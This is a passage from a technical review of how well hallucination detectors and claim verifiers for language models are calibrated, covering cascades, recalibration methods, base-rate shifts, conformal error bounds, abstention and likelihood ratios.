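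Jev's ECE was 0.099 and its Brier score was 0.153. Giving every claim a score of 0.60, the share of claims that were supported, would have produced a Brier score of 0.240. So jev's scores are quite informative, though they are not accurate probabilities. The largest error was at the bottom of the scale, where annotators considered 29% of the claims that jev scored at about 0.05 to be supported. That bin has only about 50 claims, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Near the top, between 0.92 and 0.98, the scores were somewhat too high.

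These errors are on opposite sides of the diagonal, but both show overconfidence in the verdict. A score of 0.05 means 95% confidence that the claim is not supported, but jev was wrong at that score more than a quarter of the time. The strict instructions may be part of the cause, since Astra also rejected many claims that annotators had accepted. If the annotators applied a looser standard, jev may have been estimating the probability that a claim met a slightly stricter one. Some labels may also be wrong.

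An operator can use such a score without taking it literally, by accepting only the most confident verdicts. Do Rosario and Atef tried this at several cut-offs, computing the error rates over the claims that jev still answered:

| Share of claims answered | Verified precision | False-verification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.1% | 23.2% |
| 82.8% | 87.4% | 18.7% |
| 55.8% | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| 48.7% | 93.5% | 7.2% |
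| 35.2% | 97.1% | 2.1% |

Restricting jev to the 35% of claims on which its confidence was highest cut its false-verification rate from 23.2% to 2.1%. The lower figure is uncertain, because the published rates imply that jev passed two of about 95 unsupported claims at this strictest cut-off, and a true rate of 7% would be compatible with that. The number of "supported" verdicts also fell from 289 to about 70, so a product that displays a tick beside each verified claim would lose about three-quarters of its ticks. The other 65% of claims would still need to be checked another way.

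### Passing the doubtful cases to a stronger model

In September, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposed a cascade, which accepts jev's verdict when its confidence is high and otherwise uses a stronger, more expensive language model. Do Rosario and Atef later simulated a cascade from jev to Astra using verdicts they had already collected. They split the sample into five parts, picked the confidence cut-off that worked best on four, and applied it to the fifth, so that they never scored the cut-off on the claims used to choose it. They repeated this 200 times with different splits.

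The cascade sent 29.9% of claims to Astra on average. Its balanced accuracy, averaged over the eleven datasets, was 74.1%, compared with 73.8% for Astra alone and 73.3% for jev alone. It cost $2.92 per thousand claims, about a third of Astra's $8.93. As a control, Do Rosario and Atef escalated 30.9% of claims at random, which gave 73.4% at a cost of $2.81. Their sample could not distinguish either result from Astra's accuracy, so the cascade's savings are weak evidence that jev's confidence score helps choose which claims to escalate.

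Random escalation did as well mainly because the two models were almost equally accurate. Replacing a random share of jev's verdicts with Astra's gives an expected score between 73.3% and 73.8%. A cascade can beat both models only by finding the claims that jev gets wrong and Astra gets right. Jev made 100 mistakes, and Astra was right on only 34 of those claims. Astra was also wrong on 41 claims that jev got right. So even if a confidence score identified every one of jev's mistakes, escalating them to Astra would fix only about a third of them, and the cascade would have reached 82.9%.

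Jev's confidence separates its correct verdicts from its wrong ones far from perfectly, with a selective AUROC of 0.722. Routing by confidence beat random routing by 0.65 to 2.51 points at all six escalation rates that Do Rosario and Atef tried, but only one of the six differences was larger than the spread among random draws. That difference came at the rate that looked best on the full sample, so it is also the most likely to be a fluke. Choosing the cut-off on the same claims used for scoring would have inflated the cascade's reported accuracy by 1.7 points, to 75.8%.

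The cascade's false-verification rate was 19.2%, between jev's 23.2% and Astra's 14.1%. Escalating the same share at random should give about 20.5%, so the confidence score contributed only about 1.3 points of the 4-point improvement over jev, and the rest came from using Astra more.

Liu and colleagues got a better result from cascades made only of decision models. For answers checked against a source, they used pplx's verdicts except on the fifth of items where it was least confident, which they passed to jev. Balanced accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.6%, or to 84.2% when they chose the share to pass on using separate items. Jev and pplx are about equally accurate on this task, so passing items at random would have left the score near 82.6%. The gain therefore came from using the confidence score to select them. For texts that contradict themselves, passing items on made the result worse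 at every rate tested, and for ignored instructions there was no clear gain. The benefit seems to require a second model that is good at the claims where the first is least confident.

### Entailment and agreement scores

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six methods other than decision models on 600 answers. Four small open models each answered 50 questions from each of three datasets. The scores estimate the probability that an answer is hallucinated, which here means false, and the labels come from automatic comparison with reference answers. Reversing both scores and labels to make "supported" the positive class would not change ECE or AUROC.

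| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model rates its own claims | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| LLM judge | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Entailment from retrieved passages | 0.454 | 0.510 |

Semantic entropy has by far the best calibration of the methods, but it is close to useless for telling true answers from false ones. The method that ranks answers best has an ECE of 0.39. This is the constant-score problem in a real experiment. About 57% of the answers were wrong, so a method that scores every answer near 0.57 gets a low ECE.

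The entailment classifier fails in a different way. It scored 74% of claims between 0.9 and 1.0, and its average score was about 0.9. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between the average score and the overall frequency of the predicted outcome, which here is about 0.34. So nearly all of the classifier's ECE of 0.368 comes from scores that are too high on average.

The paper defines the score as one minus the entailment probability, so scores bunched near 1 should mean that the classifier found almost no entailment. Cherif instead attributes the bunching to the classifier seeing entailment in any fluent text. The reported ECE fits the definition better, because it would have to be at least 0.47 if the bunched scores were entailment probabilities. It is also plausible that the classifier found almost nothing entailed, since only one of the three question sets comes with source passages.

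Three of the methods (semantic entropy, the judge and the retrieval pipeline) gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, so Cherif reversed their scores before computing the results. Cherif wrongly says this has no effect on calibration. The retrieval pipeline scored nearly everything about 0.94. Reversing the scores changes that to 0.06, which increases the distance from the true rate of 0.57 from about 0.37 to 0.51. The retrieval pipeline therefore ranks last on calibration largely because its scores were reversed.

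I would apply this experiment's finding about the base rate's influence to other experiments, but not any single ECE in the table.

The wrong-answer rate was 93% in one dataset, 74% in another and 2.5% in the third, so a score of 0.9 would be nearly right on the first and far too high on the third. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (November 2026) describes a method with the same problem. The method scores links between concepts in an answer and starts from a probability of one-half, but only 7% of the links in its data were hallucinated. It ranked links well but had an ECE of 0.349. SelfCheckGPT, which measures agreement between samples, had an ECE of 0.172. Neither method was fitted to the rate of hallucinations in the data. A combination of signals trained on labelled examples, which reflected that rate, had an ECE of 0.011.

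### Confidence in words

Asking a model how sure it is has a poor reputation, and some of the evidence bears it out. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, asked models to judge claims as true or false from memory, and compared their stated confidence with a measure built from two other signals. The first is the margin between the verdicts,

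certainty = |p("True") − p("False")|,

set to 1 if the two likeliest tokens express the same verdict. For the second, the model explains the claim once on the assumption that it is true and once on the assumption that it is false. A model that knows Australia's capital will name Canberra both times, even if the claim says Sydney. An entailment classifier measures how far the explanations contradict each other, and consistency is one minus that. The final score combines certainty and consistency harmonically, so that a low value of either pulls it down.

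The combined score had a lower ECE than stated confidence for every model and dataset. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.129. With GPT-4o-mini on claims that require several facts, it fell from 0.394 to 0.208. These are old models, and an ECE of 0.2 is still bad. Part of the gain may come simply from lower scores. A model that gives "True" a probability of 0.8 and "False" 0.2 gets a certainty of only 0.6, and almost any lower score will improve on confidence that is much too high. A comparison with the plain probability of 0.8 would have shown how much the extra computation adds.

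*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated confidence with the scores of a verifier that reaches its verdicts without a language model. The verifier extracts claims such as a molecular formula or a formation energy from an answer, looks them up in scientific databases, and reports the share of checked claims that pass. On 958 answers with both kinds of score, ECE was 0.093 for the verifier and 0.139 for the models' stated confidence. The models were on average 87% confident and 83% accurate. Because these averages differ by only 0.04, much of the 0.139 must come from confidence that was too high on some answers and too low on others.

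The verifier had a considerable advantage because the gold labels came from the same databases it consulted. Given that advantage, its ECE of 0.093 is perhaps surprisingly high, but its score is the share of checks passed, which isn't designed to be a probability and can only be 0 or 1 when an answer contains one checkable claim. About half of the molecular formulas that the verifier flagged were also correct. The comparison supports using an external check where an authoritative database exists, but it provides little evidence about verifiers that read prose.

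In other tests, one model's stated confidence was better calibrated than another's label probabilities. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a November test in which models chose the better of two answers, the stated confidence of Anthropic's Haiku had an ECE of 0.056 and that of its larger Opus 0.087, while the label probabilities of the decision model Clef had an ECE of 0.132. In the test by Liu and colleagues, gpt-6-sol's stated confidence was better calibrated than gpt-6-luna's label probabilities. Li and colleagues, whose *OpenHalDet* benchmark covers 17 datasets, found that how useful self-reported confidence was for ranking answers varied strongly between settings. A developer who can obtain both stated confidence and label probabilities therefore has reason to test both.

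### Which findings recur

Overconfidence is the most consistent finding. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (September 2026) found jev's choice probabilities well calibrated overall, but its average confidence still exceeded its accuracy on 20 of 22 datasets. In the same test, Gemma, an open model, had 93.6% confidence and 72.8% accuracy. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), a study of decision models as judges, found a clear exception. On its fact-related questions, most models were nearly always right, and their miscalibration was mostly underconfidence.

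The exception is consistent with the rule. With two labels, confidence in the chosen one must lie between 0.5 and 1, so a verifier that is guessing can be overconfident but not underconfident, and one that is always right can only be underconfident. Hard material therefore pushes verifiers toward overconfidence and easy material toward underconfidence, which would also help explain why the dataset mattered more than the model in the results of Liu and colleagues. An operator should expect the most exaggerated confidence on the claims that are hardest for the verifier.

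The separation between calibration and ranking also appears in HalluScan, the November study of concept links, and work on search. *Beyond Ranking* (2026), also from November, compared models' probabilities that a passage is relevant to a query with human assessors' judgements. None of the models, including jev, was calibrated before correction. After the same correction was applied to all of them, jev had a lower Brier score than several older models, mainly because it was better at separating relevant from irrelevant passages.

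Models' calibration rankings change from one study to the next. Jev's ECE was 0.019 in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the lowest of any judge there, and 0.099 on the claims of Do Rosario and Atef. These figures don't conflict, because the first is for a slightly newer version and a different task, choosing between answers. Clef was the worst calibrated model in that November test but had the best slope in the test by Liu and colleagues. *Mycelium* (2026), an October review of hallucination detection, concludes that results can't be separated from the benchmarks that produced them, and the calibration evidence is hard to interpret any other way.

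Several of the more useful results rest on little evidence. The finding that a strict cut-off reduced false verification to 2.1% comes from one model on 174 answered claims. The evidence for the source-checking cascade comes from RAGTruth alone, and the evidence for the chemistry verifier's advantage comes from one set of databases. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Do Rosario and Atef tested whether calibration held when their prompts were reworded, and Kim and Kang's results on question answering suggest that it might not.

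## How can scores be corrected, and where should the threshold lie?

A developer can often correct an overconfident verifier's scores without changing the verifier. The method, recalibration, uses labelled claims to find how often claims with a given score are really supported, and then replaces each new score with that frequency. It takes four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the claims that the verifier will check in use, and have people label them without seeing the scores.
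2. Split the sample in two. All claims from one document should go into the same part, because they share its difficulties.
3. On the first part, fit a function m that turns a raw score s into a probability m(s).
4. On the second part, compare m(s) with the labels.

Polat and colleagues fitted corrections to their chemistry verifier's scores. On 484 held-out answers, the best correction lowered ECE from 0.111 to 0.060. The Brier score fell only from 0.121 to 0.111, because most of it came from right and wrong answers with similar scores, which no rescaling can separate.

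Skipping the fourth step can make a correction look far better than it is. A method that replaces scores with observed frequencies has an ECE of zero on the data that supplied the frequencies, however badly it does elsewhere. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) reported ECEs of 0.005 to 0.013 on three tasks from HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated text. According to the paper, the final correction was fitted on the same predictions used for all reported figures. For two of the tasks, that would have produced an ECE of exactly zero, so the actual procedure may have been less circular than the description. But the paper reports no test on data left out of the fitting, so these low figures are weak evidence of good calibration.

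### Four ways to fit the correction

In the table, L(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)) is the log-odds of a score s, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

| Method | Corrected score m(s) | What the labels determine |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | σ(a + b × L(s)) | a and b |
| Temperature scaling | σ(L(s) / T) | T |
| Histogram binning | Share of supported claims in the bin that contains s | One share per bin |
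| Isotonic regression | The non-decreasing m that minimises Σ (y_i − m(s_i))² | The number and height of the steps |

Platt scaling uses the same equation that defined the calibration slope. In the earlier example, claims scored 0.9 were supported 80% of the time and claims scored 0.3 were supported 40% of the time. Fitting the equation to these figures gives a = 0.09 and b = 0.59, which changes a score of 0.99 to 0.94. The method needs few labels because it estimates only two numbers. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematics questions, found substantial improvements with only 50 labelled examples. Platt scaling does poorly when the errors don't follow a smooth S-shaped curve, for instance if only the scores between 0.4 and 0.6 are wrong. It also can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite, so a developer has to move them inward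 first.

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, T. In the same example, the best T is 1.63, which turns 0.9 into 0.79 and 0.3 into 0.37. Temperature scaling can never move a score across 0.5, which matters when a model's confidence is high but its answers are usually wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of Gemma3-1B, a small open model, had an ECE of 0.687 on science questions. Temperature scaling reduced this only to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

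Histogram binning can follow a curve of any shape, but it estimates the support rate in each bin separately. With 50 labels in a bin where 80% of claims are supported, the estimate will typically be off by about six points. Ten such bins take 500 labels, or more if the scores cluster at the ends of the range.

Isotonic regression determines its own bins, and its corrected score never falls as the raw score rises. Suppose a sample has 10 claims at each of three raw scores, and 6 are supported at 0.5, 4 at 0.6, and 9 at 0.7. The share supported drops between the first two groups, so the method merges them and gives both a score of 10/20 = 0.5, while 0.7 becomes 0.9. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, such merging reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, which leaves an operator with hardly any cut-offs to choose from. If the few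 highest-scoring claims in the sample all happen to be supported, isotonic regression also assigns them a probability of 1.

Neither isotonic regression nor Platt scaling is always better. Isotonic regression often reduced calibration error the most on the mathematics questions, but Polat and colleagues got a lower ECE with Platt scaling (0.060) than with isotonic regression (0.088). A developer with a few hundred labels should probably start with Platt scaling and switch to isotonic regression only if it does clearly better on the test data.

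### Correcting within groups

All four methods fit one correction for all claims. They would not change the scores in the earlier example of 200 claims scored 0.9, because 90% of those claims were supported overall, even though the rate was 95% for the 160 news claims and only 70% for the 40 medical ones. Fitting a separate correction for each subject would help here, but it becomes unworkable when groups overlap.

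Multicalibration algorithms handle overlapping groups through repeated small corrections. For each combination of a group and a score level, the basic version described by Detommaso and colleagues multiplies the share of claims in it by the squared gap between score and frequency. It shifts the scores in the combination with the largest product, then repeats the process until every product is small. In the example, the algorithm first moves medicine to 0.70 (0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008), then news to 0.95 (0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002). The Brier score falls by exactly these two products, from 0.090 to 0.080.

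On real data the algorithm soon starts repairing combinations that contain only a few labelled claims, and so fits noise. Detommaso and colleagues therefore repaired larger sets of claims at a time, used a Platt-type curve instead of a constant shift, and stopped when the Brier score on separate data no longer improved. Averaged over four models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the Brier score fell from 0.305 to 0.252 with the basic algorithm and 0.225 with the improved one. But a single Platt-type correction that ignored the groups reached 0.228, so most of the improvement in that experiment did not depend on using groups. The same was true within medical questions, where the average squared calibration error fell from 0.062 to 0.0070 with the single correction and 0.0064 with the improved algorithm.

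The choice of groups can matter more than the algorithm. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, grouped answers by features of the reasoning that the model wrote before answering, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. They examined computer-security answers that a topic-based correction had scored between 0.7 and 0.8. The average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right, which looks well calibrated. But only 50.0% were right when the model had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The published rates imply that these two groups contained just 34 and 53 answers, but the gap is too large to be chance.

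Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets. Here too, plain histogram binning alone achieved 65% to 86% of the total improvement over the raw scores. Fedorova and colleagues also prove that extra groups can help only if they reveal errors that the existing groups miss, and they warn that even this doesn't guarantee a gain. For a document-based verifier, it might help to group claims by the length of the source or the presence of a table.

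### Combining several scores

A developer who has several scores for the same claim can fit one correction to all of them. Valentin and colleagues extend Platt's formula:

p = σ(w_0 + w_1 L(s_1) + … + w_N L(s_N))

The weights are fitted to the labels, so a score that adds nothing can get a weight near zero. The table compares Brier scores on held-out data for the best single score after multicalibration and for the combination.

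| Dataset | Best single score | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 0.143 | 0.111 |
| HaluEval (summaries) | 0.198 | 0.191 |
| BIG-bench (mixed tasks) | 0.207 | 0.205 |
| FEVER (claims about Wikipedia) | 0.063 | 0.054 |

The gain is large only on TriviaQA, which was also the only dataset where Valentin and colleagues could include agreement between repeated answers. That signal is quite unlike a model's judgement of one answer, and combining scores probably helps most when they fail for different reasons. On FEVER, correction made the best single score slightly worse, raising its Brier score from 0.058 to 0.063.

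In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) combine seven signals about a verdict into one score, including an entailment score, the agreement between 16 candidate verdicts, and the length of the explanation. They fitted the weights on 10,000 examples from one dataset and tested them on FEVER, where the Brier score was 0.083 with this step and 0.161 without it. Part of that difference comes from accuracy, which fell from 84.7% to 77.5% without the score because the score also helps to choose the verdict. The weights still worked on a second dataset, which is encouraging, though both datasets consist of claims about Wikipedia. The paper's figures for the first dataset are inconsistent, which is some reason for caution about the rest. It reports an accuracy of 99.78% and an ECE of 0.008, which would keep the Brier score below about 0.012, but it gives a Brier score of 0.073.

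Dixit and Pandey examined 250 errors by hand and found that the most overconfident were those where the search had failed, usually by fetching a page about the wrong person or thing. Combining signals did not solve this problem, because the signals measure how well a claim fits the retrieved text and can't show that the text is about the wrong subject.

### Why a correction fails to travel

The simplest thing that can change is the base rate. Suppose a company fits its correction on a test set where half the claims are supported, and then uses the verifier on a chatbot whose claims are supported 90% of the time. If supported claims still receive the same spread of scores as before, and unsupported claims do too, then at every score there are now nine times as many supported claims for each unsupported one. In general,

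p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)],

where p is the old corrected score, p′ the new one, and π and π′ are the old and new base rates. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. At a base rate of 90% the odds become 4 × 9 = 36, or 97%. At a base rate of 20% they become 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 50%.

| Score fitted at a 50% base rate | Meaning at a 20% base rate | Meaning at a 90% base rate |
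|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 83% | 99.4% |

Applying the formula requires only a rough estimate of the new base rate. Labelling 200 random claims estimates a rate of 90% to within about four percentage points, and across that range the 0.8 is corrected to between 96% and 98%. With Platt scaling, the correction changes only the intercept, a.

The formula cannot correct for a change in the scores that supported or unsupported claims receive. Those scores can change when a chatbot moves to a newer model that makes subtler mistakes, when the documents get longer or change language, when someone rewords the verifier's prompt, or when users apply a stricter standard of support than the annotators did. They also change when a developer trains a chatbot to score well on the verifier, because the remaining unsupported claims will tend to be ones the verifier rates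 highly. In each case the developer needs to collect new labels and refit the calibration.

Such changes seem to be common. Liu and colleagues found that overconfidence depended more on the dataset than on the model, so one correction per model is not enough. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that a correction might transfer from one dataset to another but not in the other direction. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) combined a model's confidence in its answers about medical images with a separate hallucination score. The best weight on the hallucination score averaged −0.63 for open-ended questions and −0.30 for closed ones, so a correction fitted to one type would give the score the wrong weight for the other.

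Sometimes refitting isn't enough either. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer to a medical question was right. After training on questions in a textbook style, their AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 on three other styles of wording. Refitting a correction that only stretches or shifts the scores cannot recover that loss, because it leaves the answers in the same order.

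### Vectara's calibrated score

Vectara, which sells retrieval-augmented generation, attaches a factual consistency score to the summaries its platform writes. Its documentation page *Hallucination evaluation* says that a summary scoring 0.95 has about a 95% chance of containing no hallucinations. Vectara also sells the check separately, and its *Evaluate Factual Consistency API Definition* calls the output an estimated probability and recommends the service for legal and healthcare use.

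Vectara's *HHEM v2*, a post about the version of the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) released in April 2024, says that the company calibrated the model's score on the test portion of AggreFact and the summaries in RAGTruth, two benchmarks with human labels. The correction made the scores less extreme. The post reports the model's accuracy on subsets of the same two benchmarks and gives no expected calibration error (ECE) or reliability diagram, so it doesn't show how well the correction works on new data.

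A score of 0.95 can mean 95% on a customer's own summaries only if the customer's base rate matches the one in Vectara's calibration data. The post doesn't give that rate, so a customer can't apply the formula above. Consistent and inconsistent summaries would also each have to receive the same spread of scores as in the benchmarks. That is doubtful for a hospital using a recent model, because the models that wrote RAGTruth's summaries are several years old. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* acknowledges that both benchmarks are only in English, but the documentation lists eleven supported languages.

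The calibration would also have to be done for the version in use. Vectara gives an example in which a summary names a film's director and writers although the source mentions neither. HHEM 1.0 scored it 0.98 and HHEM 2.1 scored it 0.26. The customer's setup matters too. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), which compares several detectors, got better results from HHEM by adding the user's question to the source text.

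That paper also says that a score of 0.8 indicates an 80% probability of consistency, and OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* likewise describes the output as a probability. These descriptions don't test the claim, but a customer can test it by labelling 100 summaries that score about 0.95. If 90 or fewer are consistent, the score is probably too high, since a result that low would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if the score were accurate.

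Most hallucinations can go undetected even when scores are calibrated. HHEM v2 caught only 10.8% of the hallucinated summaries in RAGTruth, a false-verification rate of 89%. If hallucinated summaries are fairly rare and hard to recognise, most of them will have calibrated scores above 0.5, because most summaries that look like them are fine. Vectara suggests 0.5 as an initial cut-off, but whether that is sensible depends on the consequences of missed hallucinations and false alarms.

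### Where costs put the threshold

Let c1 be the cost of passing an unsupported claim and c2 the cost of refusing a supported one. If a claim is supported with probability p, passing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c1 and refusing it has an expected cost of p × c2. Passing is cheaper when

p > c1 / (c1 + c2).

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, which also gives the highest accuracy. If passing an unsupported claim is 20 times as harmful as refusing a supported one, the threshold is 20/21, or 0.952. The harm can also differ between claims, so a medical product might use a higher threshold for a drug's dose than for its manufacturer.

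The rule works only with true probabilities. For the overconfident verifier in the Platt example, applying a cut-off of 0.952 to the raw scores would pass some claims that are supported only 86% of the time. According to the fitted curve, the raw cut-off should be 0.993. A change in base rate also moves the cut-off. The required probability stays at 0.952, but if the correction was fitted at a 50% base rate, the matching cut-off for its output is 0.69 if the base rate rises to 90% and 0.988 if it falls to 20%.

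Besides passing or refusing a claim, many operators can send it to a person. If a review costs r and the reviewer is always right, the cheapest policy is to pass claims that score above 1 − r/c1, refuse those below r/c2, and review the rest. With c1 = $20, c2 = $1 and r = $0.50, the operator passes claims above 0.975, refuses those below 0.5, and reviews those in between. At the same c1 and c2, reviewing is never worth the money if it costs more than about 95 cents. If reviewers make mistakes, the range of scores worth reviewing is narrower.

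### Bounding an error rate

An operator who can't quantify the harm from each kind of error may prefer to cap the rate of one kind. Conformal methods do this without assuming that the scores are calibrated. To keep the false-verification rate at or below α, the operator collects n unsupported claims, scores them, and passes only new claims that score above the k-th highest, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down. With 199 unsupported claims and α = 5%, k is 10. A new unsupported claim is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10 in 200 chance of landing above the cut-off. The method needs at least 19 unsupported claims for a 5% bound.

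*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) uses a version of this procedure with about 600 hallucinated examples per dataset. It rounds k up instead of down, so the error rate can exceed the target, but by less than 0.2 percentage points with that many examples.

The argument assumes that the new unsupported claim is exchangeable with those in the calibration set, meaning that any of them was equally likely to be the new one. This assumption fails if the chatbot starts making subtler errors, but it still holds if only the base rate changes, because the procedure uses only unsupported claims. That is an advantage over a recalibrated probability, which depends on the base rate.

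The bound applies to the average over all unsupported claims. If 80% of them come from news and 20% from medicine, false-verification rates of 2% and 17% average out to 5%, so the guarantee holds even though the rate for medical claims is more than three times the bound. The bound also applies to an average over possible calibration sets. With 199 claims, the true rate for an operator's particular set will usually lie between about 2% and 8%. The guarantee therefore provides little information about any one claim, and it does not ensure that 95% of the passed claims are supported. It also does not limit how many supported claims the verifier refuses. A program that gave every claim a random score would meet the bound by refusing about 95% of all claims.

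Some conformal methods bound the opposite error. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, calibrate on questions that a model answers correctly. For each of several suspicion scores they compute

q = (1 + number of calibration questions with at least as high a score) / (1 + n).

If 2 of 99 calibration questions look at least as suspicious as the new one, q is 0.03. The method raises an alarm when one q is very small or several are fairly small. With five scores and a 5% limit on false alarms, a single score can trigger the alarm on its own only if its q is at most 0.0044, and a q that small requires at least 228 calibration questions. The proven bound is stronger than one that holds only on average over calibration sets, because with a large enough calibration set it holds with high probability for the particular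 set in use. But it limits false alarms about correct answers, not missed hallucinations, so it protects the chatbot's operator from needless warnings more than it protects the reader. The labels come from word overlap with reference answers, so the guarantee applies to answers that look right by that measure.

### Declining to answer

Selective fact-checking allows a verifier to abstain. Evaluating it requires two figures: the share of claims the verifier answers (coverage) and its accuracy on those claims. Abstaining raises accuracy only if the verifier would be wrong more often on the claims it declines than on those it answers. The strict cut-offs for the decision model jev described earlier raised accuracy but left most claims unanswered.

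Goswami and Kurra report an improvement that required a much smaller sacrifice. When HALT-RAG abstained on about 11% of summaries, the share of its hallucination warnings that were correct rose from 71.2% to 79.8%. Their other figures imply that the share of hallucinations it caught fell from 85% to 77%. That fall may be harmless if abstentions were counted as misses, since a person would see those summaries. Otherwise, the system became less likely to flag hallucinations, and more got through. The paper doesn't make clear whether abstentions were counted as misses.

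Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested an agent that searches the web and scholarly databases, runs code when useful, and can answer "uncertain". It abstained on 6 of 95 claims and was right on 97.8% of the other 89. A simpler system with the same model and ordinary web search answered all 95 and was right on 97.9%. Each made two mistakes, so abstaining produced no visible gain. Yang argues that the agent was still right to be cautious, because five of the six claims rested on web pages rather than stronger sources. But most of the claims it answered also rested on web pages.

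A fairer comparison would let the simpler system drop its own least confident claims. Yang measured how errors accumulate as confidence falls, and the simpler system did better here too, with an average error of 0.8% across all levels of coverage, against 1.8% for the agent. There were so few mistakes that the difference could easily be chance. Before paying for an abstaining verifier, a developer can check whether it makes fewer mistakes than an ordinary verifier with a confidence cut-off at the same coverage.

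## How far should one verdict, or several, change a belief?

GPT-6 Astra returns a verdict without a score, and so do many other verifiers. A reader can still work out how far such a verdict should change a belief, using Bayes' rule and two error rates that any labelled test supplies. The rule is simplest in odds. A claim with a 60% chance of being supported has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. After a verdict,

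new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where

likelihood ratio = P(verdict | claim supported) / P(verdict | claim unsupported).

The likelihood ratio for a "supported" verdict is the verifier's sensitivity divided by its false-verification rate. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by 10, while a ratio of 1, which a verifier would have if it passed claims at random, leaves them unchanged.

Forensic scientists use the same arithmetic. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) describes a division of labour in which the expert reports only the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds, meaning the odds before the evidence. An expert who compares two samples may know how often samples from different sources match, but has no special knowledge of the rest of the case. Similarly, a verifier's developer can measure its error rates but not the share of claims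 from a customer's chatbot that are supported. To make the ratios easier to understand, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes describes the strength of support in words. A ratio of 50 is "moderate" support, 500 is "moderately strong" and 5,000 is "strong". The single verdicts examined below multiply or divide the odds by between about 3 and 22, which is moderate support at most.

### What one verdict is worth

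Do Rosario and Atef tested Astra and jev on 297 supported and 198 unsupported claims. Their counts give these ratios:

| | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims passed | Ratio for "supported" | Ratio for "not supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 218 of 297 | 28 of 198 | 5.2 | 0.31 |
| jev | 243 of 297 | 46 of 198 | 3.5 | 0.24 |

The next table applies the ratios to three priors.

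| Chance of support before the verdict | After Astra's "supported" | After jev's "supported" | After Astra's "not supported" | After jev's "not supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 47% | 7% | 6% |
| 60% | 89% | 84% | 32% | 26% |
| 90% | 98% | 97% | 74% | 68% |

If only a fifth of the claims are supported, a claim that Astra approves has little more than a 50% chance of being supported. If nine-tenths are supported, even a claim that Astra rejects is probably supported. So when a company's chatbot is usually right, most of its verifier's rejections are probably mistakes.

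Jev's approval is weaker evidence than Astra's, but its rejection is slightly stronger, because Jev rejects only 18% of supported claims and Astra rejects 27%. The contrast is much larger between gpt-6-sol and pplx, which tied at about 82.7% balanced accuracy when Liu and colleagues had them check answers against a source. Going by their error rates, an approval from gpt-6-sol multiplies the odds that a claim is supported by about 12, and a rejection divides them by about 3. For pplx, the corresponding figures are about 3 and 21. That makes gpt-6-sol the better choice for someone who needs to trust approvals, and pplx the better choice for trusting rejections.

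These ratios are estimates. Astra's 5.2 is based on only 28 wrongly passed claims, and its 95% interval runs from about 3.7 to 7.4. With a prior of 60%, that range gives an approved claim an 85% to 92% chance of being supported. The ratio is also an average over eleven datasets, so a reader who knows that a verifier handles tables badly has good reason to use a lower ratio for a claim about a table. Cuellar mentions an argument by the statisticians Lund and Iyer that Bayesian reasoning does not justify adopting another person's likelihood ratio.

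### The prosecutor's fallacy

Astra passes only 14% of unsupported claims, but the share of passed claims that are unsupported can be much higher or lower, because it also depends on the prior probability that a claim is supported. That share is 44% with a prior of 20%, 11% with a prior of 60%, and 2% with a prior of 90%.

Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Cuellar illustrates it with a murder case, altered for privacy, in which police found a zipper pull in the defendant's yard that matched the victim's jacket. About 5 million matching pulls existed in the state. Cuellar guesses that another 500 million did not match, so a random pull from elsewhere would match about 1% of the time, giving a likelihood ratio of 101. A prosecutor might present that as odds of 101 to 1 that the pull came from the jacket. But before the comparison, the odds that this particular pull was the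 missing one were about 1 in 505 million, and multiplying by 101 raises them only to 1 in 5 million. (Other evidence about the defendant could justify much higher prior odds.)

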